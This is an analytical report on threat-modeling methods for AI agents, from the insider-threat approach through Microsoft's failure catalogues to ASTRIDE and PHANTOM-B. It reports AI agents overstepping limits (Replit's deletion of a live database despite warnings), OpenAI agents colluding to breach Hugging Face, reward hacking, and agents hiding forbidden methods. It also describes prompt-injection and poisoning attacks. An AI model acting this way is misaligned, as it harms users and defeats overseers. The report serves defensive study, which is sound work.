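*Taking Maestro in Stride*, a blog post from the security consultancy Bishop Fox, reports that some organizations handle this by starting threat modeling with the assumption that their own agents are insider threats. It does not name the organizations or say how well this has worked. It argues that STRIDE still works for agents, but that an agent has no fixed role because it can be a process, a data store and an actor at once.

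The team would put a trust boundary between the agent and everything it can reach, and ask the same questions about the agent as about a dishonest employee. In Bishop Fox's example, an agent that books business travel can write to the approvals database, so it could approve a trip that nobody had authorized, which is tampering. The team can prevent this by giving the agent read-only access to approvals, without knowing whether the cause would be a malicious prompt, a misunderstanding or a wrong goal.

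This would have prevented the Replit deletion, and Replit's main change follows the same logic. Its chief executive, Amjad Masad, wrote on July 20, 2025 that the deletion was "Unacceptable and should never be possible", according to NDTV. He promised to separate test databases from live ones, and Replit's documentation now says that a published app gets its own production database. SaaStr reports that the agent can work only on the test database by default. Replit also made data easier to restore, gave the agent access to Replit's documentation, and added a mode in which the agent can discuss plans but not change anything.

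SaaStr doubts that the planning mode enforces a freeze. A team that treated the agent as an untrusted insider would enforce a freeze by removing its write permission until Lemkin restored it, instead of relying on eleven warnings.

The Hugging Face case is a harder test of the insider approach, because OpenAI already distrusted its agents enough to isolate them. The isolation failed partly because all the agents shared the package service, and many used the same credential for it. A diagram of a single agent would not have shown that agents could reach each other, but a team could have found this by drawing two agents and asking how the package service told them apart.

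A company can usually expect some of its employees to refuse to join a theft, or to report it, but more than 90% of the 533 agents already in contact with each other when the attack began joined in. METR also noticed that agents understood each other's very short messages immediately, perhaps because they were copies of the same or similar models. Having one agent approve another's actions may therefore be a weaker safeguard than having two people sign a payment.

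OpenAI changed its security on the assumption that any single barrier can fail. It removed the package service from its research environment, locked away the research model, and now requires two separate layers of network isolation for risky tests. It also expanded the monitoring of its models' written reasoning. If staff cannot show within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity. OpenAI says this monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. It made that claim in hindsight, and when monitoring did raise an alert on June 27, staff let the run continue.

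### What the insider model leaves out

The objection to the insider model is that it describes what an agent did but does not explain why. After the Hugging Face incident, METR called for independent investigations of causes as well as events. According to The Decoder, METR wants investigators to ask whether particular training runs reinforced the misbehaviour and whether the developer's planned fixes would reliably address the cause.

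OpenAI's technical report partly explains the agents' behaviour by how they were trained. One agent was supposed to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original, but it gained access to the original, copied it, and was rewarded. Other agents earned rewards for getting around missing tools in unintended ways. OpenAI found that such reward hacking became more common during the training that produced the research model. OpenAI had also trained its models to work together through an official tool, and it believes they extended this habit to channels they were not supposed to use.

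On this account, the attack on Hugging Face was a larger version of behaviour that training had rewarded. OpenAI is the only source for this account, because METR's investigation did not cover training. A rise in cheating during training also does not prove that the rewards for cheating caused the attack. The impossible tasks and the long time agents had to work on them probably contributed, since agents that worked longer were more likely to join in.

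If training is the cause, better barriers will not stop the next model from trying to get past them. OpenAI therefore plans to penalize unsafe behaviour in more of its training and set thresholds at which it will intervene in a training run. It also plans to test models for misconduct even if it never intends to release them.

Instructions matter too, although they are unreliable. OpenAI later repeated the test with the system prompt and software from its Codex coding product. In preliminary experiments, this could reduce the agents' tendency to compromise systems outside the task to less than 1% of its earlier level. But the original instructions had also limited the agents to the intended method, and the agents responded by trying to hide that they had used another one. Replit's agent also disregarded Lemkin's warnings, and neither Replit nor Lemkin has shown whether training, the length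 of the conversation or something else was the cause.

The two positions support different decisions. A team designing a product should start by treating the agent as an untrusted insider, because limits on access work even when nobody knows why the agent misbehaves. The team still won't know from those limits how often the agent will try to exceed them. An organization has to estimate this for a human adversary, but a developer can measure it for an agent by running the same model thousands of times, then change the training or the instructions and measure again.

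The access limits are still necessary even if the rate falls. A hundredfold reduction would have left about seven of the 700 agents that attacked Hugging Face. According to METR, a single agent found the working credentials and, the next day, the first way into Hugging Face's servers.

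## Listing attacks and accidents together: Microsoft's catalogues, 2019 to 2026

The July 2026 break-in was an attack on Hugging Face, but for OpenAI it may have been partly a training accident, because its agents had earned rewards for cheating. A team that works from a list of only attacks or only accidents will see one side of such an incident. One remedy is a single catalogue that names both kinds of failure, with a description and an example of each. Microsoft has published several since 2019. They have become better at naming accidents, but most of the detailed guidance around them is still about attacks.

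### Seventeen failures in one list

Siva Kumar, O'Brien and colleagues (2019) wrote the first catalogue, *Failure Modes in Machine Learning*, for Microsoft and Harvard University's Berkman Klein Center. More than 200 papers on attacks against machine learning had appeared in two years, and earlier lists covered either attacks or accidents. Siva Kumar and colleagues wanted a vocabulary that developers, security staff, lawyers and policymakers could share. They tested an early version with teams across Microsoft and 23 outside partners. Developers and lawyers often pictured the failures as familiar software attacks, such as data theft.

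The catalogue lists 11 intentional failures, in which an adversary tries to subvert the system, and six unintentional ones. The intentional failures include poisoning the training data, recovering private data from a finished model, and hiding a backdoor in a model that someone else will use.

| Unintentional failure | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | The stated reward differs from what the designers meant | Game-playing agents score points in ways nobody intended |
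| Side effects | An agent disrupts its surroundings while pursuing its goal | A robot moving a box knocks over a vase |
| Distributional shifts | The system cannot adapt to conditions unlike those it knew | An agent that avoided lava in training fails when the lava moves slightly |
| Natural adversarial examples | The system misreads an input that nobody altered | Researchers search for hard cases and find ones that confuse it |
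| Common corruption | Ordinary flaws in an input cause errors | Fog, noise or a change of brightness in a photograph |
| Incomplete testing | The team did not test under realistic conditions | The wind has knocked down a stop sign |

Siva Kumar and colleagues define an unintentional failure as one where the system produces a "formally correct but completely unsafe outcome". That describes the robot, which did move the box, but not the agent in the lava, which failed as measured by its own reward, or a classifier that misreads a foggy photograph. Incomplete testing is more a cause of failures than a failure. The definition also describes a hiring model that accurately predicts the choices of prejudiced managers, but the list does not include bias.

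Hallucination and goal misgeneralization are also missing. The second omission is understandable, since Koch and colleagues did not publish the CoinRun experiment until 2021. The entry nearest to goal misgeneralization is distributional shifts, but its lava example shows an agent losing its skill. A team that read it would learn to check whether an agent still copes in a new setting, and that check would miss the CoinRun failure because the agent coped very well.

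Siva Kumar and colleagues also give much more information about the attacks than about the accidents. For each attack, they record whether it compromises confidentiality, integrity or availability, how much the attacker has to know about the model, and whether the attack breaks the usual rules of access. For each of the six accidents, they record only what is compromised, and the entry is always "Safety of the system", which they never define. A team can use "confidentiality" to choose a defence, such as returning less detail with each answer, but an entry that is the same for every accident doesn't help them choose one.

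The access column has a "No" for seven of the eleven attacks. In model stealing, for example, an attacker rebuilds a model by sending it ordinary queries. Researchers copied a credit-risk model on the BigML service this way, with 1,150 queries in ten minutes. Any customer could have sent those queries, yet the owner lost the confidentiality of its model. When the shop leaked a stranger's order, a property also failed although nobody overstepped their access.

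### What Microsoft says it changed

Siva Kumar and colleagues report that Microsoft used the catalogue to make company-wide changes to its Security Development Lifecycle, the security steps that its product teams follow. In another version of the text, they write that engineers who build machine learning systems now have a threat model to work through before release. Security staff also have a "bug bar", a scale for rating how serious a newly found weakness is. These are Microsoft's own statements, and Siva Kumar and colleagues give no figures for how many teams used the new material or what it helped them find.

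The two documents that put the catalogue into practice have no entries for the six accidents. *Threat Modeling AI/ML Systems and Dependencies* (Marshall, Parikh and colleagues, 2019) describes 11 threats, which are the catalogue's 11 attacks. The bug bar, also by Marshall, Parikh and colleagues (2019), "focuses entirely on intentional/malicious behaviors". This makes some sense, since a bug bar helps staff decide how urgently to fix a security hole. But Siva Kumar and colleagues tell engineers to read the catalogue first, then the threat modeling guide, then the bug bar, and an engineer who did so would find the accidents only in the catalogue.

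The guide's review questions, however, are broader than its list of threats. Marshall and colleagues ask how a team would notice outputs that were wrong but caused no reported error, a question Fabrikam could not answer when its sales forecast went wrong. They also ask whether the team could explain a sudden drop in the model's confidence, and how it would detect a skew in the quality of its training data. They put these questions under data poisoning and recommend measuring the variation in training data every day. The hospital that took over a cancer center could have used the same measurements, although nobody had poisoned its records.

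### Shostack's objections

Adam Shostack reviewed the new documents in January 2020, in Shostack + Friends' *Threat Modeling Thursday* (2020). He liked the attempt to bring attacks and accidents into one framework, and said he offered his criticisms with sympathy for how hard the problem was.

He was surprised by how little he found on bias. Distributional shifts might cover it, he wrote, but that is a poor prompt to look for bias because representative data can also be biased, as in the hiring example. Three of the eight review questions about harm to customers were about trolling or bad publicity. He thought they reflected Microsoft's experience with Tay, a chatbot that Twitter users corrupted through the conversations it learned from. He allowed that Microsoft might deal with bias elsewhere, as it does in harms modeling, its method for working out how a product could hurt people. Even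 so, he thought some redundancy would help.

Shostack's sharpest criticism concerned the first attack on the list, in which someone adds noise to an X-ray image so that a model changes its reading from normal to abnormal. Siva Kumar and colleagues thought that this attacker was not misusing the system in a technical sense, because he prepares the image offline and submits it as any user would. Shostack sketched a hospital's system and disagreed. He argued that the attacker needs write access to the hospital's image store to put the altered X-ray back where the model will read it, and that altering the image is tampering, which is plainly a traditional kind of misuse.

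They are probably picturing different systems. Suppose a website lets anyone upload an X-ray for an automatic reading. A man who alters his own chest X-ray to support an insurance claim uses only the access that every visitor has, and he changes nobody else's records. Siva Kumar and colleagues list this attack as a compromise of integrity, which they define as only authorized parties being able to modify the system. By that definition, the system's integrity is intact, because the man has not modified it. In the hospital, adding the same noise to the same image is tampering, and access rules for the image store would stop most people from doing it. A single "No" cannot be right for both systems. Shostack called the column "a poster child for why diagrams are so helpful in threat modeling".

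He did not claim that STRIDE would have done better, and he would not expect people using it to discover noise attacks without special training. He left open whether it was better to treat the new attacks as subsets of STRIDE, as he was trying in his own courses, or to build a new model, as Microsoft had.

Marshall and colleagues had already partly taken the first option by giving each attack a "traditional parallel". They compare recovering private training data to information disclosure, a random misclassification to denial of service, and fooling a self-driving car with coloured light to elevation of privilege. Some of the parallels are loose. For model stealing they suggest two, followed by a question mark. They offer no parallels for the accidents, and STRIDE would supply few, because a failure caused by a foggy photograph, for example, gives nobody extra rights and discloses no information.

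### The 2025 taxonomy for agents

In April 2025 Microsoft's AI Red Team, which tests AI systems by trying to make them fail, published a second catalogue, for AI agents. *Taxonomy of Failure Mode in Agentic AI Systems*, by Bryan, Severi and colleagues, lists 27 failures and sorts them by result, whereas the 2019 catalogue sorted them by cause. Sixteen are security failures, which are losses of confidentiality, integrity or availability. The other 11 are safety failures, which affect "the responsible implementation of AI" and typically harm users or society. In its announcement, Microsoft gives the example of a safety failure in which a system serves some users worse than others although nobody told it to.

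A second division separates novel failures, which only agents can have, from existing ones that matter more in agents. The novel ones include an organization losing the ability to do its own accounts after it hands them to an agent.

Sorting by result is an improvement because it lets an accident count as a security failure. In one example, agents pass data to each other and lose the labels that mark some of it as classified, and the last agent shows the classified data to a user who has no right to see it. This counts as a security failure even though there is no attacker. In another example, a manager asks an agent for advice about an employee who is doing badly. The agent has full access to the personnel system, decides that dismissal is best, and dismisses the employee without asking. Bryan and colleagues call this excessive agency and also list it under security.

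They do not apply the rule consistently, though. Three of their safety entries have examples in which a security property fails:

- An agent runs short of storage and deletes every existing record in a database to make room for new ones.
- A user discussing one record says "get rid of it", and the agent deletes the whole table.
- An agent asks for permission to send an email without saying what is in it, and a sensitive document goes to people who should not have it.

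The deletion of Lemkin's database could therefore go on either side, because it resembles both excessive agency, a security failure, and the first two examples above. This ambiguity does no harm if the same people read the whole list, but in a company where one group handles security and another handles responsible AI, each could assume that the other was responsible for accidental deletion.

The table compares the 2019 and 2025 catalogues on the failures in the earlier sections.

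| Failure | 2019 catalogue | 2025 taxonomy for agents |
|---|---|---|
| Distribution shift | Has an entry | No entry |
| Bias | No entry | Two entries, on biased users or agents and on unequal priorities |
| Hallucination | No entry | Has an entry |
| Goal misgeneralization | No entry | No entry, but "agent misalignment" is a possible effect |
| Damage by an agent with no attacker | Reward hacking and side effects | Excessive agency and several safety entries |

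Part of the gap in the right-hand column is deliberate. Bryan and colleagues leave out failures that agents inherit from the underlying model unless the agent adds something new to them, so a team building an agent also needs a list of model failures. Bryan and colleagues say that "agent misalignment", in which an agent pursues a purpose its user or creator did not want, can come from an attack or from flawed data or models. They treat it as a consequence, so their list of failures contains several attacks that lead to it but little about how training could cause it.

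Their one case study is also an attack. They sent an email assistant a message instructing it to forward correspondence about the company's code to an outside address. The assistant stored the instruction in its memory and obeyed it for 4 of 10 relevant emails. When the researchers told the assistant to check its memory before every reply, it forwarded more than 80% of the relevant emails. They ran no comparable experiment on a safety failure.

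### Accidental misuse in the 2026 guidance

Microsoft (2026) announced in February that it was expanding its Security Development Lifecycle for AI. The announcement's examples are nearly all attacks. In one, an attacker poisons an identity-checking model so that it accepts a picture of a raccoon with a monocle. Some of the additions, including better monitoring of AI systems and ways of shutting them down safely, would also help against accidents.

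The change is clearest in other guidance Microsoft had published by the end of that month. *Proactively identifying, assessing, and addressing risk in AI systems* says that threat modeling for AI "must also account for accidental misuse", meaning failures that cause harm without malicious intent. It describes three common patterns, in which users overestimate what a system can do, use its answers for purposes its designers never had in mind, or accept wrong answers.

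"Misuse" is an odd word for some of these accidents. The tribunal in Moffatt's case blamed Air Canada, not the customer who believed its chatbot. Microsoft partly answers this objection by saying that people typically over-rely on a system because its design makes errors hard to spot. All three patterns involve a user who trusts the system too much or where they shouldn't. A team using them would more easily identify a case like Moffatt's than that of an applicant whom a biased screening system rejects, since the applicant never sees the system's output.

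Microsoft's guidance goes further by telling teams to begin with what they want to protect, and it counts users' safety and the correctness of answers among those assets. A team at Fabrikam that listed correctness as an asset would have had to ask how the forecast could be wrong, which none of its 17 STRIDE questions required.

The guidance also recommends a change in method, with teams ranking threats by impact alone and using likelihood to decide how to respond. Frequent failures need automatic controls, while staff may be able to handle rare ones. Hernan and colleagues took rare flaws seriously because an attacker can trigger them on purpose. Microsoft points out that scale can have the same effect without an attacker, since a failure that occurs once in a million interactions can happen thousands of times a day in a product with users around the world.

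Microsoft is not consistent about this. *Complete AI threat modeling*, an undated Microsoft summary of much the same method, advises teams to map misuse "based on adversarial intent". It does mention over-reliance, and recommends that systems signal when they are uncertain. But a team that followed its steps literally would look for accidents only after considering attackers, if at all.

### Seven additions in June 2026

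The revision of the taxonomy for agents came out in June 2026, after a year in which the red team had tested agents that companies were already using. Microsoft's *Updating the taxonomy of failure modes in agentic AI systems* adds seven failures:

1. An attacker plants instructions in a plugin or tool that agents use.
2. Instructions that look like part of the task redirect the agent's goal.
3. A compromised agent claims rights that it does not have, and another agent believes it.
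4. Text or images on a screen carry hidden instructions to an agent that operates the computer.
5. An adversary introduces material early in a session that biases the agent's later steps.
6. A malicious server exploits the protocols that connect agents to tools.
7. An agent reveals its own inner workings, such as the names of its tools or the rules for when it must ask a person.

None of the seven is an accident, though the last comes closest. Microsoft says an agent may reveal such details when someone simply asks, and a curious customer could ask without meaning harm. Microsoft includes the failure because attackers can use the answer.

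The way Microsoft gathered its evidence probably explains this. A red team imitates attackers, so a year of its work would show which attacks succeed but not how often agents delete the wrong table for ordinary customers. Incident reports would give a better idea of that, and Replit's deletion of Lemkin's database happened during the same twelve months. The revised list still covers such a deletion, because Bryan and colleagues' list already had entries for it. But Microsoft tells teams to include the seven new categories in their red-team testing, and it has not done the same for any accident.

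The second addition, which Microsoft calls goal hijacking, resembles an unintentional failure called goal misgeneralization. In both, a capable agent works towards the wrong end while seeming to do its job. An adversary's text causes hijacking, whereas misgeneralization arises from training. Separating trusted instructions from outside content can prevent hijacking, but it would not help the CoinRun agent, which had no outside content to misread.

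Some of Microsoft's new defences work against both attacks and accidents. Microsoft recommends that agents ask for a person's approval more often when an action is hard to reverse, that fixed rules decide when they must ask, and that the request be written from the actual commands instead of the agent's description of them. With these defences in place, Replit's agent would have had to show Lemkin the command to delete live data and wait for his answer.

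### The Berryville and OWASP lists

The Berryville Institute of Machine Learning (BIML), a machine learning security research group, starts from the design of a system instead of from attacks on it. Its first catalogue, *An Architectural Risk Analysis of Machine Learning Systems* (McGraw, Figueroa and colleagues, 2020), appeared two months after Microsoft's and lists 78 risks in a generic machine learning system. BIML adapted the list to large language models in January 2024.

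Gary McGraw, who leads the work, avoids the common term "adversarial machine learning" because it implies an attacker doing something difficult. In a slide presentation, McGraw says that security risks sometimes need no attacker and that insecure systems invite attacks. By this reasoning, a weak design is worth recording before anyone has thought of a way to exploit it. The approach is close to the 1999 memo's broad sense of "threat". It might still miss a biased screen or an unreliable forecast, because its aim is security.

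OWASP includes accidents by using the word "security" broadly. The "Misinformation" entry in its list for language models would cover Air Canada's chatbot, although no security property failed there. Its newer list for agents has ten entries, which Microsoft's *Addressing the OWASP Top 10 Risks in Agentic AI* summarizes. Attackers cause most of these problems, but at least three can happen without an attacker. Ambiguous instructions can lead an agent to misuse a tool, a single fault can spread through several agents, and "rogue agents" may have drifted or been taken over.

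Microsoft staff helped review that list, and its summary gives a reason to include accidents. An agent can be "working as designed" and still take steps that a person would be unlikely to approve. Calling this a security risk helps because a security team then has to deal with it. However, "rogue agents" covers both attacks and accidents, which need different repairs. Shutting the agent down works for both, but afterwards the team has to find an intruder if it was an attack, or retrain or reconfigure the agent if it was an accident, as with the two hospitals whose alarms began to miss sepsis.

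### What a long list gives up

An engineer at a whiteboard can remember STRIDE's six categories but not the 78 risks on the Berryville list, and McGraw introduces only ten of them when he presents it. If Microsoft kept all 27 of its 2025 entries, the taxonomy for agents now has 34. Asking about all of them for each of the five parts of Fabrikam's diagram would take 170 questions, compared with 17 for STRIDE. Bryan and colleagues reduce the work by saying, for many entries, what kind of system is likely to be affected, but a team still has to open the document and read it.

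However, a short word only helps people who already know what it covers. Shostack conceded that "tampering" will not make most engineers think of faint noise on an X-ray. When Siva Kumar and colleagues presented unfamiliar failures to developers, the developers reinterpreted them as familiar ones. A catalogue can teach developers the difference before the meeting, and STRIDE can then prompt them during it. Shostack's PHANTOM-B tries to do both with a short checklist specific to language models.

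Catalogues also go out of date faster than STRIDE. Microsoft's 2019 list had no entry for hallucination, and its 2025 taxonomy needed seven additions after about a year. Kohnfelder and Garg's six categories have lasted since 1999, partly because they include so little detail about how each threat happens.

A list of risks can also lose its connection to a diagram. The Berryville group kept that connection by first drawing a generic system, with ovals for processes, rectangles for collections of data and arrows for information, and then attaching its risks to the components. Shostack + Friends' *Threat Model Thursday* welcomed the result as a step towards structured analysis of machine learning, and saw little value in arguing over whether to call it risk analysis or threat modeling. Shostack has since sketched diagrams of his own, because some people who talk about threat modeling machine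 learning mean threats to a system, such as model theft, and others mean threats from it (Shostack + Friends' *Five Threat Model Diagrams for Machine Learning*).

The accidents in Microsoft's 2019 catalogue are mostly threats from the system, and some are hard to place on a data flow diagram. Common corruption is easy to place, because a blurred scan arrives along one arrow. Distribution shift is a mismatch between two elements, the store of old records used to train the sepsis alarm and the flow of new readings it now receives. A reviewer who checks each element separately, as STRIDE per element requires, will find nothing wrong. Reward hacking starts in the training process, which a diagram of the finished product may leave out.

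Side effects affect things that nobody drew on the diagram, such as the vase or, in OpenAI's case, Hugging Face. Incomplete testing does not appear on the diagram because it concerns what the team did, so it belongs with the last of Shostack's four questions, "Did we do a good job?"

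## Adding a category or a second checklist: ASTRIDE and PHANTOM-B

A team that finds Microsoft's catalogues too long for a whiteboard session can make a smaller addition to STRIDE. ASTRIDE, released in December 2025, adds a seventh category for attacks on AI agents. PHANTOM-B, which Adam Shostack released in July 2026, keeps the six categories and adds a separate checklist of eight prompts for reviewing the parts of a system that call a language model. ASTRIDE hardly helps with failures that have no attacker. Most of PHANTOM-B's prompts concern such failures, but there is little evidence yet of how well it works for teams.

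### The A in ASTRIDE

Bandara, Hass and colleagues (2025), in *ASTRIDE*, add A for "AI Agent-Specific Attacks" because they think STRIDE does not capture the new threats to agents. The category has four main entries:

- Prompt injection, in which an adversary puts text in the agent's input and the agent follows it as an instruction.
- Context poisoning, in which false or hostile material gets into the agent's memory or the text it is working from.
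- Reasoning subversion, in which someone steers the steps by which the agent decides what to do.
- Unsafe tool invocation, in which the agent uses a tool in a way that does damage.

These descriptions follow common usage, since Bandara and colleagues name the threats without defining them.

As the terms are ordinarily used, prompt injection, context poisoning and subverting an agent's reasoning all require an attacker, but unsafe tool invocation does not. Replit's agent made an unsafe tool call when it deleted Lemkin's database, and nobody had attacked it. A team could log that deletion under ASTRIDE's A category if it ignored the word "Attacks" in the name. ASTRIDE's software suggests several defences, including access control on the agent's calls to other programs, which would have prevented the deletion whatever the cause.

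The new category also overlaps with the original six. Each STRIDE category corresponds to the failure of a security property, while A only indicates that the attack targets an agent. Microsoft's researchers used prompt injection to make an email assistant forward private correspondence. That attack belongs under A, but it is also information disclosure because it breached confidentiality. The A category may still be a useful reminder, but mostly of attacks that STRIDE already covers in principle. It would not have helped with Fabrikam's forecast or the biased hiring screen.

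### How Bandara and colleagues tested it

ASTRIDE is also software that automates threat modeling. Three models that accept images each list the threats they find in a system diagram, and gpt-oss, OpenAI's openly released language model, merges the lists. To train the three models, Bandara and colleagues automatically generated about 1,200 records, each pairing a diagram with labelled threats and suggested defences. They trained on two-thirds of the records and split the rest between validation and testing.

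Bandara and colleagues measured loss, a number that falls as a model's output gets closer to the labels. Loss stayed higher on the validation records than on the training records, by a factor of up to three. They acknowledge this as a sign of overfitting, meaning that a model has partly memorized its training examples. They also printed some of the models' answers from before and after training. In one diagram, Llama-Vision found only prompt injection before training, but afterwards it also found context poisoning and unsafe tool invocation.

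The ASTRIDE paper does not report how many threats the models missed or invented across the roughly 200 test records, and it does not compare the models with a human analyst. Its conclusion that ASTRIDE "significantly improves the accuracy of threat identification" therefore depends on a handful of examples. Even a high score on the test records would have shown mainly that the models could reproduce labels written by a program. Those labels contain only STRIDE threats and attacks on agents, so they would not teach the software to flag a model that treats women unfairly.

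*STRIDE-AI* (Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz, 2026) redefines STRIDE's six letters and adds none. (An older method with the same name applies STRIDE to assets such as training data.) Tampering becomes the poisoning of data or models, and elevation of privilege becomes bypassing a model's safety training. The new definitions are narrower than those in the 1999 memo. For example, information disclosure becomes model inversion, in which someone recovers training data by querying the model. A team that took this definition literally would miss the shop's leak, because the support model read the stranger's order from the order table, not from its training data.

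Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz tested a chatbot in a sandbox with 50 hostile prompts, running each one three times. After they stripped formatting from incoming documents and marked customers' emails as untrusted text, the attacks' success rate fell from 80% to 15%. The defences helped, but a team using ordinary STRIDE might have chosen the same ones, and the study did not compare the two approaches.

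### PHANTOM-B's eight prompts

Shostack meant PHANTOM-B for teams that already use something like STRIDE. In his example, a company's product has a front end that passes customers' requests to a language model the company downloaded from Hugging Face. The team applies STRIDE to the whole diagram and PHANTOM-B only to the front end and the software that runs the model. For both of those parts, the team asks how each of PHANTOM-B's eight problems could occur.

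| Prompt | What the team looks for | Needs an attacker? |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | Text that the model could follow as an instruction, in a message, web page, image or document | Yes |
| Hallucination | Output that conflicts with facts, arithmetic or common sense | No |
| Anthropomorphization | Places where people expect the model to behave like a person | No |
| Non-explainability | Decisions that someone will have to justify when nobody knows why the model made them | No |
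| Training issues | Bad data in the model's training, whether or not someone planted it | Not always |
| Over-reliance | Output that people accept without checking | No |
| Missing security engineering | Ordinary security work that the team has skipped | Not always |
| Biases | Slanted or unequal answers that would be unacceptable in this use | No |

Shostack distinguishes accidents from attacks only for training issues, but the other answers in the last column follow from his descriptions. Five of the eight problems can happen without an attacker, and two can happen with or without one.

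Prompt injection is the only one that always needs an attacker. A language model processes the company's instructions and the user's text as one stream of tokens, and Shostack considers the problem unsolvable for now. In his hypothetical example, a model approves expense claims, and an employee gets the company to pay for a stay at the Ritz by adding a story about a grandmother who found it better to approve an occasional extravagant expense than to argue. Asking the model to judge whether its input is safe is a weak defence. A fixed rule that sends large claims to a manager would work regardless of the story.

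Anthropomorphization is the least familiar item. People expect a chatbot that calls itself "I" to feel guilt or to respect an order, so they write "do not do X" and regard the matter as settled. Lemkin's eleven warnings to Replit's agent are an example. Shostack's white paper raises the possibility that mentioning X even makes it more likely. Shostack + Associates' *Threat Modeling LLMs* (2026), the firm's recap of his August talk at the Black Hat security conference, claims more strongly that such instructions "tend to backfire". Neither cites an experiment. Either way, a team that wants to prevent X should remove the permission to do it.

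For non-explainability, the team asks who will need a justification for the output, and when. An employer that uses a model to screen résumés may have to explain why it chose one applicant over another. Like the Replit agent's claim that it had "panicked", the model's own explanation is not reliable evidence of the reason. The output also varies from run to run, which makes the decision hard to reproduce.

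Training issues include deliberate poisoning, as well as the jokes and errors that a developer collects by accident when gathering text from the whole internet. Shostack cites a 2025 study by Souly and colleagues in which about 250 documents were enough to poison models of very different sizes. He lists bias separately because it is usually accidental and people can disagree about it. For example, someone might argue that a model that always portrays company directors as white men is accurate, since many boards look like that. Poison can have much broader effects than bias, and an attacker can make it take effect only when a particular phrase appears.

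Over-reliance, unlike anthropomorphization, doesn't require anyone to think of the model as a person. People accept its output because checking would take time or money, or because the model is convenient to blame. Shostack describes a student in one of his courses who called a language model's diagram "pretty good" although it had no trust boundaries, which the class had just discussed. A team could make the same mistake by accepting ASTRIDE's list of threats without checking it, and Bandara and colleagues count less dependence on human experts as one of ASTRIDE's benefits.

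Missing security engineering is a catch-all category, as Shostack admits. For problems in it, the team goes back to STRIDE and the rest of its usual security work. The shop's leak of a stranger's order belongs here because an ordinary access rule would fix it.

Shostack describes bias as three threats to the business: it may give bad answers, appear to give bad answers, or break the law. The list only indirectly covers an applicant whom the screen wrongly rejects. Framing bias as a business risk probably helps to get a company's attention, but a company that hears no complaints and expects no lawsuit could decide that its bias is acceptable.

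PHANTOM-B has no prompt for distribution shift or goal misgeneralization. It does not apply to the Epic sepsis model or a sales forecast, since neither is a language model. Its over-reliance prompt might still lead a team building an agent to ask what the agent can do without a person's approval, which could limit the damage from a wrong goal.

### Limits that Shostack accepts

PHANTOM-B is for organizations that call a language model, whether it runs on their own machines or at a provider such as OpenAI, and does not try to cover threats to those who train one. Callers cannot change the training data or remove the biases they inherit, but they can test for the biases that matter in their product and choose a different model. A company that trains a hiring model on its managers' past choices needs more than PHANTOM-B, because its problem is in the training labels. Shostack's own comparison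 of tools recommends the Berryville list for people who train language models.

The eight items are prompts rather than categories. A team is supposed to start from a general threat and look for specific cases in its own system, and Shostack warns that some cases won't fit neatly under any heading. An invented package name could come up under hallucination or over-reliance, and either is fine as long as somebody writes it down. The drawback is that the items are not tied to properties, so a team has no clear way to tell when it has finished with one. With STRIDE's information disclosure category, it can at least go through every data store and list who can read it.

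Shostack also left out defences, because other guides cover them and they change faster than the threats do. The obvious defence against over-reliance is to have a person check the output, but according to Shostack + Associates' *Strategy for threat modeling AI*, businesses will not fund regular review of a language model's outputs. If that is right, a team that discovers over-reliance could limit checking to a few consequential decisions, or stop the model from making those decisions.

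### What is known about PHANTOM-B in use

Shostack + Associates says it developed PHANTOM-B on its own projects and then with clients, including large cloud companies and global banks. In *Why PHANTOM-B?*, Shostack says that it has been validated with such firms and that a team can apply it in under an hour to any system that uses a language model. The firm has not published figures on what teams found or missed with it.

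The argument for a short list also comes from the firm's client work. Dandy writes in *Why threat modeling is the technique that survives AI disruption* that engineers who spend an afternoon on a longer catalogue keep finding threats they already knew from STRIDE, and lose interest in the work. This is plausible, and it explains why Shostack tried to leave out anything that ordinary threat modeling should catch. But Dandy works for Shostack's firm, which sells courses on threat modeling, and gives no count of how often this happens.

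There seems to have been no independent trial or detailed criticism of PHANTOM-B since the Black Hat talk. The closest is *Hugging Face Supply-Chain Attack & PHANTOM-B* (2026), a blog post by the security company Security Arsenal, which praises the tool for being light but does not report using it. The company draws four questions of its own from PHANTOM-B, about where a model came from, what happens when it loads, what it can reach, and what it does with untrusted input. These are good questions about malicious model files, but none would lead a team to consider bias, hallucination or over-reliance. If other security staff read PHANTOM-B the same way, they will skip the parts of it that STRIDE lacks.

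Shostack (2026), in *The Pentagon, China, AI and PHANTOM-B*, applies the over-reliance prompt to a real incident. CNN reported in September 2026 that a false intelligence report had brought the US military close to an operation against a Chinese ship. An analyst had used a chatbot that misidentified the ship's cargo, and officials discovered the error only shortly before the planned operation. Shostack argues that the prompt could have led to a checkpoint, such as a form for recording whether someone has checked the key facts. A commander might also have asked which parts of the report came from AI.

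CNN's account doesn't suggest that anyone tampered with the chatbot or saw something they should not have, so STRIDE would have had no category for the error. PHANTOM-B has one, but that is a judgement in hindsight about a single case. Its prompts are also for people designing a system, while the analyst seems to have just used a chatbot to write a report. Nobody would have applied PHANTOM-B there unless the military had treated its whole process for producing intelligence reports as the system to examine.

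### Three AI methods on one company's e-mail system

Díaz Ferreyra, Kumar and colleagues (2026) provide some independent evidence about similar methods in *Emerging Challenges in Threat Modeling for GenAI-Augmented Systems*. They tried three threat modeling methods for AI on a real system at a small company in Germany. They chose the methods from a literature search in June 2025, which was too early to include ASTRIDE or PHANTOM-B. Of the 337 papers the search found, eight described suitable methods.

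The company's system processes emails from customers and writes market reports for them. Its diagram has 10 processes, 7 data stores, 27 data flows and 2 outside parties. Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues focused on four processes that use generative AI and the data flowing in and out of them. They then checked which of the ten risks on OWASP's list for language models each method had found.

The AI-as-a-Service framework lists STRIDE threats for groups of assets, such as data and models. ADMIn sorts attacks by whether they target a dataset, a model or its input. ThreatFinderAI is a software tool that draws on public collections of known AI attacks.

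| Risk on OWASP's list | AI-as-a-Service framework | ADMIn | ThreatFinderAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | Missed | Found | Found |
| Sensitive information disclosure | Found | Found | Found |
| Data and model poisoning | Found | Found | Found |
| Unbounded consumption | Found | Found | Found |
| Supply chain vulnerabilities | Missed | Missed | Missed |
| Improper output handling | Missed | Missed | Missed |
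| Excessive agency | Missed | Missed | Missed |
| System prompt leakage | Missed | Missed | Missed |
| Misinformation | Missed | Missed | Missed |

The tenth risk, which concerns how some systems store and search text, did not apply. All three methods missed five of the other nine. Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues single out excessive agency, meaning that a model can do more than it should without a person's approval. The five also include misinformation, a striking omission for a system that writes market reports, because a wrong figure is one of the first failures a customer would notice.

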